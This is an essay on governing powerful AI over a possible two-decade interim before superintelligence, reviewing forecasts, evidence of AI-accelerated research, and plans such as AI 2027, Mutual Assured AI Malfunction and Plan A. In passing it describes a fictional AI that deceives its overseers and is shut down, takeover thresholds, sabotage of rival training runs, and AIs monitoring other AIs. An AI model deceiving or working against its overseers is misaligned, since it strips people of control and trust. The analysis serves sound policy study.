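# Governing two decades of powerful AI before any superintelligence

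## What a long interim means and why it is possible

A long interim is a period of about twenty years in which powerful AI is in wide use but superintelligence has not arrived. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. It is the subject of much of the writing on the longer-term side of AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, institutions and company practices people use to steer the development and use of AI. In a long interim, people would have to govern very capable machines for decades, without the sudden break that many published plans expect.

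A long interim is one of several possible futures. Forecasters disagree about how likely it is, and some of the best known sharply lowered their estimates in November 2026. Part of the disagreement is over what the terms mean, so they need careful definition.

### Where the thresholds lie

*Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for the newsletter of the research group Forethought, calls AI transformative once it is capable enough to bring dramatic, civilisational change. Ord gives three examples: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because what comes after it is likely to disrupt existing plans, so plans should produce their benefits before then.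 Sub-transformative AI is highly capable and widely used but falls short of the threshold. A long interim is a period of roughly two decades with AI of this kind.

Any one of Ord's examples is enough to end the interim. If cheap automation permanently put half the population out of work, the interim would be over, even if no system anywhere came close to being able to seize power. A long interim can still include lesser disruption. Ord imagines double-digit unemployment by 2035 in a world where transformative AI has not arrived. There is no natural line between that and 50%, and nobody could say with confidence that the job losses were permanent until years afterwards.

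Ord accepts that the terms are vague but defends them with an analogy. Hikers in a valley can see a cloud on the mountain and sensibly pack ropes for it, even though once they are climbing through thickening haze, none of them can say at which step they entered the cloud. The cloud is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level across most tasks, and the clear air above it is superintelligence. He thinks we are already in the haze. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that current frontier models, the most capable in existence, should count as AGI. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher but grants that the point is debatable.

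### Three routes to a long interim

Capabilities might advance slowly, people and organisations might be slow to adopt what laboratories invent, or governments might keep developers from building superintelligence.

The case for slow progress in capabilities draws on the history of the field. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that AI researchers tend to herd around fashionable ideas. They sidelined neural networks for decades, and one architecture, the transformer, has dominated for most of the last ten years. Publishing more papers may not help. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare benchmarks to false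 summits, because researchers see how much work remains only after they reach one. This evidence makes a stall conceivable but does not show that one is under way, and the measurements of 2026 suggest that progress is not stalling.

Slow adoption is the better-developed argument. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that are usually lumped together as "AI progress". Methods are the underlying techniques and the capabilities they give, such as large language models. Applications are products built with them, such as a code editor with AI inside. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, often with changes to organisations, norms and laws. Each needs its own measure. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses benchmarks for methods, studies of professionals at work for applications,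 surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the stage at which society has adapted. A benchmark score is therefore evidence about methods and little else. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, but answering exam questions is different from the work lawyers do.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls the gap between a method and a dependable product the capability-reliability gap. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice, but this took over two decades because each round needed real roads and safety limited how much larger one round could be than the last. In medicine, the health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in internal validation. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians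 with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in validation the model had in effect been given the answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, drawing on the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners who electrified saw no substantial gain in efficiency until they redesigned whole factories around the production line. This required new process control, more autonomy for workers, and different hiring and training. Firms could only discover these changes by experiment, industry by industry.

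The comparison shows that a lag of decades is possible even when nobody doubts a technology's importance, but not how long the next lag will be. AI's could be shorter, because a firm can often adopt it through software it already runs, whereas a factory owner had to rebuild a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even if a free product reaches everyone in a day, people still need time to change their habits and learn the risks. They suggest that generative AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer when measured by intensity of use. A harder objection is that AI might help organisations reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that much of what an organisation knows isn't written down anywhere, so an AI system would have to acquire this tacit knowledge sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm.

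A long interim could also be deliberate. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for frontier AI developers to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has gone further and drafted *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for an international agreement.

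The kind of slowdown now under discussion would not produce a twenty-year interim. Tao Lin, an Anthropic researcher giving his personal view, forecast "broadly superhuman" AI in about 1.3 years and urged companies to cut their research to a quarter of its current pace, according to The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*. If the remaining work stayed the same, his proposal would stretch 1.3 years to a little over five. To reach twenty, governments would have to hold AI capabilities nearly fixed through several changes of leadership.

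### What the forecasts predict

Published forecasts concern different events, and a common mistake is to compare their years without checking what each one predicts. Ord reports two forecasts alongside his own. One is from Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among those who expect AI to advance quickly. The other is from Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI and expects a longer wait. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on how such predictions could be scored, gives the definition and result from a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction) that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* gives figures from early 2026 for the public forecasting site Metaculus. The newest forecast is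 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), in which the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, revised its dates on 10 November.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Kokotajlo, as cited by Ord | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
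| Erdil, as cited by Ord | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, from Lee | AI that beats top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Median 2050 |
| Metaculus, from TechBullion | "AGI" | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development |

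The Metaculus row is the hardest to interpret because TechBullion quotes the percentages without the criteria for resolving the question. Such criteria can be narrow. Narayanan and Kapoor found that another Metaculus question, on "human-machine intelligence parity", depended on exam problems in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040, but we can infer little about the economy from that. The panel's figure also calls for caution because the institute computed its median only over futures in which AGI arrives before 2100.

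Differing definitions do not explain all the disagreement among forecasters. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra all estimated the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, though their distributions overlapped a good deal. Ord concludes that a sensible person should hold a broad distribution, and his advice to planners differs from what a single date would suggest.

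His figures imply a chance of somewhere between 10% and 50% that transformative AI arrives after 2046, twenty years after he wrote. His 80% interval of 3 to 100 years runs from 2029 to 2126, which leaves a 10% chance of arrival before 2029 and a 10% chance after 2126. His median is 2038, so 2046 falls between the median and the end of the interval.

Narrowing this down requires assuming a shape for the curve. If the upper half is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of waiting time), the step from 12 years at the median to 100 years at the 90th percentile fixes its width, and the chance of a wait longer than 20 years is about 38%. Spreading the probability between those two points evenly over the calendar years from 2038 to 2126 gives about 46%. Ord gives neither number. His definition also joins its examples with "or", whereas his forecast joins takeover ability and faster progress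 with "and" and drops unemployment. A world could meet the looser definition years before it met the forecast's stricter condition, so the chance of a full interim under the looser definition can only be lower.

Even Kokotajlo's distribution, as it stood before November, allowed for the scenario. Ord reads it as giving a 24% chance to dates after January 2037, when the next two presidential terms end. Its 90th percentile fell after 2050, so the chance of a date after 2046 was between 10% and 24%.

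### The evidence of 2026

The strongest evidence against a long interim is how fast capabilities have grown, above all inside the companies that build frontier models. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes at a given success rate. In late 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached a record 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. By May 2026, The Decoder reported, METR had estimated the newer Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks could measure.

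A 50% success rate is low for most jobs. At 80%, Opus 4.5's time horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. It is also unclear how long a horizon a model would need to automate a profession. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to a system that could replace a company's software engineers, and they looked for other measures.

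The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, also jumped with Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, is titled for the size of the jump but gives reasons to be cautious about it. Anthropic may have used more computing power than the trend predicts, in which case progress would slow again with later models. The company may also tune its models more closely to the benchmarks it runs internally, which would inflate its scores. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

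The data on those models come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI in the research.

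That last estimate matters most for the interim. If AI helps to build the next model sooner, and that model helps even more with the one after it, the gains compound. This loop, called recursive self-improvement, could take AI past Ord's threshold long before 2046.

Outsiders cannot fully verify the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions on the grounds that the details would give competitors a roadmap. He agrees that AI speeds up the research but says it is hard to tell by how much. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's other reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to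 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make any later rate look fast. Employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to twelve times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, objecting to the sample size and the framing of the questions. The estimate could also be too low, since automating more of the research might speed it up further.

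Developers' own claims are bolder and harder to check. Anthropic reported in June that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. On an internal test of speeding up training code, results rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Tom's Hardware noted that these figures were self-reported and unaudited, and appeared days after the company filed to go public.

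METR's report changed minds quickly. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. A miss that large is a reason both to update and to treat the new model as tentative, especially since the group says it has reached no strong conclusion about where the old one went wrong. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that as recently as February the group, which wrote *AI 2027*, had judged progress to be at two thirds of the expected pace and pushed AGI back to between 2029 and 2032.

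Forecasters who expect slower progress have a worse record. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored eighteen months of predictions and found that nearly all were too slow, especially those of superforecasters. This is a reason to give somewhat less weight to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 forecast, though an error over eighteen months does not imply a proportional error over decades.

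Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy the technology. One company doubling its pace on checkable tasks is a gain in methods, but it is far from doubling the world's technological progress, and productivity statistics may not change for years. Observer's columnist claims that the effects of AI already deployed would take more than a decade to spread through institutions and labour markets even if all progress stopped today. The columnist gives no calculation, but the electricity case makes the claim believable. Even Lin, whose timeline is short, expects that replacing physical labour will require better robots, and then billions of them.

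This is a good reply to forecasts of sudden mass unemployment. It is a much weaker reply to the takeover criterion, which a system could meet without having any customers. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to that concern by distinguishing capability from power. They accept that capabilities will probably grow indefinitely, but argue that people can still keep a capable system from acquiring dangerous power through audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic shut-offs. They also consider superintelligence, as most people conceive it, incoherent, because they think AI should be compared with a person who also has AI. Their claim about control may be right, but the history of electrification cannot support it.

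The speed limits are also weakest in AI research. The developer is its own first customer, much of the work is code that a machine can test, and no hospital or regulator has to approve a new model before it is used. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that automation of this work would increase gradually, with no single moment of takeoff. METR's findings fit that so far, since Anthropic's researchers still use the models mostly as assistants. But if a gradual increase doubled the pace of research within a year, the interim would be much shorter than twenty years.

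Adoption could thus stay slow for some time while frontier capabilities advance quickly. If so, slow adoption alone would not secure a long interim, which would also require an obstacle to further capability or a decision to stop. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would slow progress within twelve months, but it had little confidence in that finding, and twelve months is a small part of the two decades in question. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He concludes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs more time than this, or if it fails when 2027 passes without the crucial events.

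## How plans built around one decisive moment work, and what they leave out

A decisive-moment plan aims its main measures at a single short period that settles how the AI transition turns out. A plan that fails if nothing decisive happens in 2027 is usually of this kind. So are many of the best-known plans for advanced AI, with good reason. If superintelligence could arrive within a few years and one mistake could be fatal, it makes sense to work backwards from that mistake. The approach runs into difficulty if the decisive period comes very late, because powerful AI will have been spreading through society in the meantime.

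### The shared structure

These plans differ over who should act, but they follow much the same sequence. Companies or states race to build more capable AI because each fears what a rival would do with a lead. Once AI does much of the research, the race speeds up, leaving only months or a few years to change course. Only a handful of companies can build frontier models, and only one or two governments can restrain them, so a few people's choices decide the outcome. Somebody then takes an emergency measure, such as shutting down a suspect system or signing a treaty. If it works, the original danger cannot easily return.

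Each step depends on the one before. A treaty between two governments can hold back AI only while those two governments control most of what is needed to build it. A shutdown is justified only if something better follows. A long interim disrupts the sequence early, because capabilities have time to spread from their first developers to ordinary users, firms and states. By the time the emergency comes, the people making the decisions may no longer have enough control over AI to carry them out.

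Plans built around one decisive moment are appealing partly because of how philosophers define the worst outcomes. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or through a collapse or tyranny from which people could never recover. Such a catastrophe is decisive in the sense that humanity can no longer recover from its mistakes afterwards. A planner who thinks this way will naturally look for the point at which recovery would become impossible, and for a measure that stops humanity from reaching it.

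But the definition concerns whether a loss is permanent, not how quickly it happens. It would also cover accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms wear down resilience until a further shock causes collapse. The further assumption that AI's worst outcome would arrive quickly is reasonable for a misaligned superintelligence but much less obvious for weaker systems.

The purest version of the emergency measure is the pivotal act, an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Suppose a careful developer builds a very powerful AI and keeps it under control. A less careful developer will soon build another, so the first developer's care delays the danger only briefly. Yudkowsky argued that to make the world safe, the first developer must use its AI to do something large enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. His stock example,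 in *AGI Ruin* (2022), was an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He offered it as a stand-in for measures he did not want to name.

The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch objected in 2022 that a developer planning a pivotal act gives everyone else a reason to fear it and to race harder. He thought many institutions acting over time could achieve the same result without any one of them forcing it on the rest. His objection matters even more in a long interim, because a pivotal act is not available then. An AI able to stop every other developer on Earth would be well past Ord's threshold for transformative AI, so people with sub-transformative AI have only the slower methods that Critch preferred.

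### Four plans

*AI 2027* has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". It is presented as a prediction, not a recommendation, so the slowdown ending is a plan only in the loose sense that it describes one way things could go well. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has built Agent-4, an AI that outperforms every human at AI research and may be working against its makers. A leaked memo makes this public in October 2027. A committee of company leaders and government officials restricts the system, catches it deceiving them and shuts it down. The US government then gives OpenBrain much of the country's computing power, and the company's staff build successors that reason in language people can read. By the middle of 2028 they have an aligned superintelligence, and the United States has a deal with China.

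In the scenario, almost everything depends on one committee's decision and the nine months or so after it. The rest of society is mainly shown being affected by the results. People lose their jobs and receive payments. The company releases a superhuman AI to the public, with instructions to improve public feeling about AI. The scenario mentions this instruction only in passing, though it would be the central scandal in a book about democracy.

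In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that one state's bid for dominance through AI threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. A state that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, and one that keeps control could dictate terms to everyone else. Rivals therefore have a motive to sabotage the project, perhaps by covertly degrading its training runs or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. The prospect of sabotage should deter states from making the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe that it already describes the position of the leading powers.

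Besides deterrence, their strategy includes nonproliferation, which means keeping capable models, their weights and the necessary chips away from dangerous users. Whether this can work for long is disputed. They also want states to become more competitive by making their own chips, writing laws for AI agents and limiting the disruption from rapid automation.

The paper's most useful idea for a long interim is its distinction between "tame" and "wicked" problems. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is tame, since researchers can define success and test for it. Getting countries to cooperate against misuse and keeping society stable during automation are wicked, because each attempted solution can create new difficulties and the work is never quite finished. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that managing AI risk isn't primarily a technical challenge. However, their main deterrent,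 the threat of sabotage, does little about the wicked problems. Sabotage needs a target, such as a large data centre, and there is none when a million firms have each handed part of their work to AI.

If the deterrent worked, it could lead to a long period in which no state dared to build superintelligence but all kept using the AI they had. The later chapters on agents, automation and public information would then matter more than the sabotage.

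*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, sets out a plan for a single imaginary company, Magma, which wants to reduce risks on the scale of human extinction. Until AI greatly accelerates research, Magma builds more capable models as fast as it can to stay at the frontier, and spends most of its safety effort on preparation. It tries to make others aware of the risks, secure its models, and get ready to use AI for safety research. The plan can end in several ways. Magma could develop AI systems trustworthy enough to take over the safety work from its human researchers, join a coordinated pause lasting months or longer, or deliberately become uncompetitive.

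This is sensible advice for a company that expects the acceleration soon. If the acceleration takes twenty years, Magma would spend those years competing as hard as it can and preparing for an event that is still far off. It would look much like any other AI company, and would add to whatever harm the ordinary spread of AI was doing.

The fourth plan is Plan A, the central proposal of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*.

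| | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Hendrycks and colleagues | Clymer | AI Futures Project, Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Under a year, from October 2027 | Open-ended standoff | Until the company reaches an end point | 2029 to about 2040 |
| Actors | One company, the US government, China | Rival states; AI and chip companies | One cautious company | US and China, then most countries; dozens of companies |
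| Main measures | Shut down the suspect AI; build successors with readable reasoning | Threat of sabotage; nonproliferation; competitiveness | Stay at the frontier; prepare safety work and security | Locate chips; inspect data centres; publish research; cap capabilities |
| End condition | Aligned superintelligence and a deal with China | No fixed end | Trusted AI does the safety work, developers pause, or the company drops out | Confidence in alignment, then superintelligence |
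| Misuse | Mainly theft of models | Chip tracking, secure weights, safeguards in models | Mainly security against theft | Monitored zones for AI-assisted industry |
| Work | Payments to people who lose jobs | Measures against the disruption of automation | Outside its aim | A dividend for every citizen |
| Delegation | Leaders rely on AI advice | Laws for AI agents; human control of military command | AI takes over safety research | AI advisers, then AI control of nuclear weapons |
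| Public knowledge | A public AI told to improve opinion of AI | Measures on censorship and inaccurate information | Warnings about AI risk | AI forecasters for voters, media and politicians |

In both scenarios, very advanced AI creates the money that makes up for lost work and gives the advice that makes up for poor judgement. During a long interim, neither the money nor the advice would be available on that scale.

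### Plan A and its explosive decade

Plan A is the hard case because it includes a decade of waiting. It recommends a course of action and predicts what would happen if governments adopted it. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's launch post, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the mechanism. Its author contributed some of the scenario's text, but the post gives his own opinions. The two governments begin with the chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so officials can direct new ones to licensed buyers. They trace existing chips through sales records and the huge power demands of data centres. The planners estimate this would find 98.5% of them. All these chips go into data centres that the other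 side can audit, so neither government has to trust the other.

Companies may then train stronger models under a ceiling on capabilities, which both governments raise at the same rate. All AI research is public, so that dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the other's computing power. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the ceiling at roughly the level of the best human experts and set enormous numbers of AIs at that level to work on alignment. These AIs stay in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. When people are confident that the systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give the systems the final say over dangerous tools such as nuclear weapons. Human governments keep control of day-to-day policy.

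The planners do address the years before superintelligence, with proposals for income, public judgement and the misuse of new technology. But the interim they planned for has a very unusual economy. In a post introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe it as roughly doubling every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

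ITmedia's Japanese article *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* gives somewhat different figures for the same period, with AI replacing about 85% of labour by 2035 and growth of about 100% a year. The two employment figures roughly agree. About 60% of American adults work today, and if employment fell in proportion to the labour replaced, about 9% would still have jobs.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. (The footnote reads "200x orders of magnitude", which the reader rightly takes for a slip.) Growth of 200 times in ten years averages about 70% a year. Doubling every year would multiply output more than 1,000 times over the decade, so annual doubling can only describe the faster part of it.

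Every version of these numbers is far past the threshold for transformative AI. It is hard to imagine growth of 70% a year without at least a doubling in the rate of technological progress. The planners also rest their safety case on keeping the AIs locked in, which would make little sense if the AIs could do little harm outside. The effect on employment is more debatable, since many people in the scenario might be employable but have stopped looking for work. Few would keep a dull job on the citizen's dividend, which Astral Codex Ten puts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. ITmedia puts the 2035 figure nearer $1 million.

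Plan A is therefore a plan for a slow passage through the transformation, not for a long interim in which the economy would still grow at roughly its usual rate.

### If AI progress stalls by itself

The scenario's delay is deliberate, and its authors think AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. Scott Alexander writes in his Astral Codex Ten post that if AI is on course to deliver only "a few cool gee-whiz AI innovations in the 2040s", he is wrong about everything and none of this matters either way.

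That is candid, but it concludes too quickly that little is at stake if superintelligence comes late. Commenters on the Astral Codex Ten post objected. One recalled the argument that the best preparations for superintelligence are quite different from the best preparations for AI as a normal technology, and asked how the plan would adapt if progress were slower than expected. Another pointed out that even without a takeover, people could face an extreme concentration of power, or gradual disempowerment, in which they lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps.

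The effect on Plan A depends on when the stall came. If it came before 2029, there might be no deal. In the story, the American government acts because several alarming advances convince it that events are getting out of control. Astral Codex Ten borrows Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens only in a crisis, so planners should have something ready for one. A slow interim might never produce the right kind of crisis.

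A stall after the deal would be stranger, because governments would have set a limit that no company could reach, and nobody would know whether the obstacle would last two years or thirty. The governments would presumably keep inspecting. Some of what they had built would still be useful, especially the knowledge of where the chips are and the habit of letting outsiders into data centres. Public research would help new companies compete, but it would also help people with bad intentions.

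The social half of the plan would fare worse. Its politics depend on a surplus so large that almost everyone gains, including people who lose their jobs and people who wanted AI to go faster. If the economy grew at 3% a year, it would expand by about a third in a decade instead of 200-fold. Governments would then have to fund any dividend by taking money from some people, which would mean an ordinary political fight. The tools for public judgement would also be weaker, because the planners envision AI forecasters good enough to persuade voters which policies will work. And the plan might never reach its end condition, because that depends on vast numbers of expert-level AIs doing the alignment research.

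Astral Codex Ten's main concern is what happens as the deal ages, and it gives several reasons why governments should not wait more than a decade or two. Arms control agreements fall apart. New START, the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years. The undiscovered 1.5% of chips could support a secret project, which the planners think would need somewhat more than a decade to become decisive. Cheaper computing could eventually let a university laboratory carry out dangerous training runs. The longer AI is delayed, the longer people live with other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that it might have helped them avoid.

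A natural stall would weaken some of these worries. If companies ran out of ideas for making AI more capable, a secret project probably would too. But chips could still get cheaper, which would spread existing capabilities further. The governments would be running demanding inspections to guard against a threat that still had not appeared, while the harms people noticed came from AI well below the ceiling.

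### What twenty years would add

First, all four plans lack a way to work without an end date. Even Hendrycks and colleagues, who give no deadline, focus mainly on preventing a particular event. An emergency measure can be expensive and unpopular because people expect it to end. Officials can cancel holidays for a month, but they can't run a ministry that way for twenty years. A planner who doesn't know whether the interim will last three years or thirty has to choose measures that are worth having in either case.

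A long interim also involves too many decision-makers to bring together for a single deal. A deal over chips can work because few factories make them, but the decisions that matter in the interim belong to hospitals, insurers, schools, courts, small firms and anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to run and modify. Most of them would never think of themselves as taking part in an AI transition, and each may have a good reason for letting AI do a little more this year than last.

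Governments would also change, since Americans will hold five presidential elections between now and the end of 2046. Plan A begins with what Astral Codex Ten calls a "hypothetical wise statesman president", and the deal would then have to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036 before the handover. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likens the scenario's politics to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set self-interest aside. The comparison is a little unfair, because the planners gave China self-interested reasons to agree, including that it was losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. But it is harder to believe that five elections in a row would each produce a wise president than that one would.

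Finally, some harms have no single cause that a policy could remove. If a government closes one route to fraud, criminals look for another. A retraining scheme that suits clerks in 2030 may be useless to technicians in 2038. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls these wicked problems. Over two decades, they would take up most of a government's time.

Even a successful emergency measure would leave the problems posed by existing AI. Semafor argues that if frontier development stopped today, existing capabilities would still drive years of innovation and growth as companies built more data centres. If so, a successful pause could replace a sudden transition with a long period before superintelligence, and supporters of emergency measures would need a plan for those years.

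### Could ordinary politics handle the rest?

Defenders of decisive-moment plans have a serious reply, which is that most of what is at stake depends on the decisive moment, and that parliaments, courts and regulators can handle everything else, as they did with earlier technologies. One of the readers who raised the problem under the Astral Codex Ten post imagined a shorter version of this reply, that it is probably better to mishandle a world of ordinary AI than a world on the way to superintelligence, and more or less accepted it.

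The argument about stakes is strong. ITmedia reports that Plan A puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10–30%. Anyone who believes that estimate should be willing to neglect a great deal of ordinary harm to reduce the risk. It is also reasonable for a plan to specialise. A plan for preventing nuclear war doesn't have to include a pensions policy. A long interim therefore wouldn't by itself show that these planners chose the wrong subject. How much effort each future deserves is a separate question, which depends on its probability as well as its stakes.

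The claim about ordinary politics is much weaker, and it fits badly with what some of the same people believe. Astral Codex Ten calls the American political system "usually sclerotic" and lists increasingly dysfunctional politics among the dangers that grow while people wait. In Plan A, AI advisers revive that system. It is hard to believe both that politics needs superhuman forecasters to get through the 2030s and that it will manage for twenty years without them.

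Ordinary politics can probably correct many of the harms of an interim, as a defender could answer. Voters can remove a government whose retraining scheme has failed, and the next one can try something different. This is a good reason not to treat every problem with AI as an emergency. But the defence fails where the harm damages people's ability to correct it. If officials have relied on AI for so long that nobody in the department can check its work, electing new ministers won't restore the lost skill. Nor will it restore the bargaining power that workers lost along with their jobs. Gradual disempowerment is worrying because people might notice it only when they no longer had the power to reverse it.

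The reply also treats the decisive moment as separate from the years before it, even though those years would determine who was in charge and what they could do. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post noticed that the scenario depends on American leaders having adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The reader asked why a government worried about AI, and facing voters who disliked the AI companies, wouldn't just take them over. Ordinary politics would settle that question well before any treaty. If superintelligence came in 2045, officials would have to respond with whatever inspectors, laws and public trust had survived the previous twenty years.

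Critics of decisive-moment plans seldom offer alternatives that are as detailed. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a follow-up post on open questions, says that nobody has publicly worked through a rival proposal in nearly as much depth. Most rival proposals stay abstract so that they fit many possible futures, which makes their drawbacks and contradictions harder to find. The AI Futures Project recommends "scenario scrutiny", which means writing a plausible, concrete story in which a proposal succeeds and noticing what goes wrong while writing it.

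Some planners start from several futures. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, against which policymakers can test their policies. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports on a workshop in July 2026 at which 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations mapped two very different futures and looked for actions worth taking in 2026 under both. Starting from several futures suits a long interim better than starting from a single date. But Larsen's complaint still applies, because an action that sounds sensible in every future may be too vague to help in any of them. A usable plan would have to set out who does what about a particular harm, and what they do when it comes back in a different form five years later.

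## Misuse: how dangerous capabilities spread and how defences keep up

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or making a pathogen. It is hard to plan for over a long interim because attackers don't need superintelligence and the danger returns each time a new capability spreads. A capability that only a few companies can afford this year may be affordable to a small criminal group several years later, even if the best models have stopped improving by then.

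### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains the trend with a simple model, in which an AI system's performance depends on how much money its developer spends on computing power for training. The same money buys more performance over time, because chips deliver more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. A developer can therefore match last year's performance for less money, so more people can afford to do it. The paper calls this the access effect. A developer who spends the same amount as last year also gets a better model, which the paper calls the performance effect.

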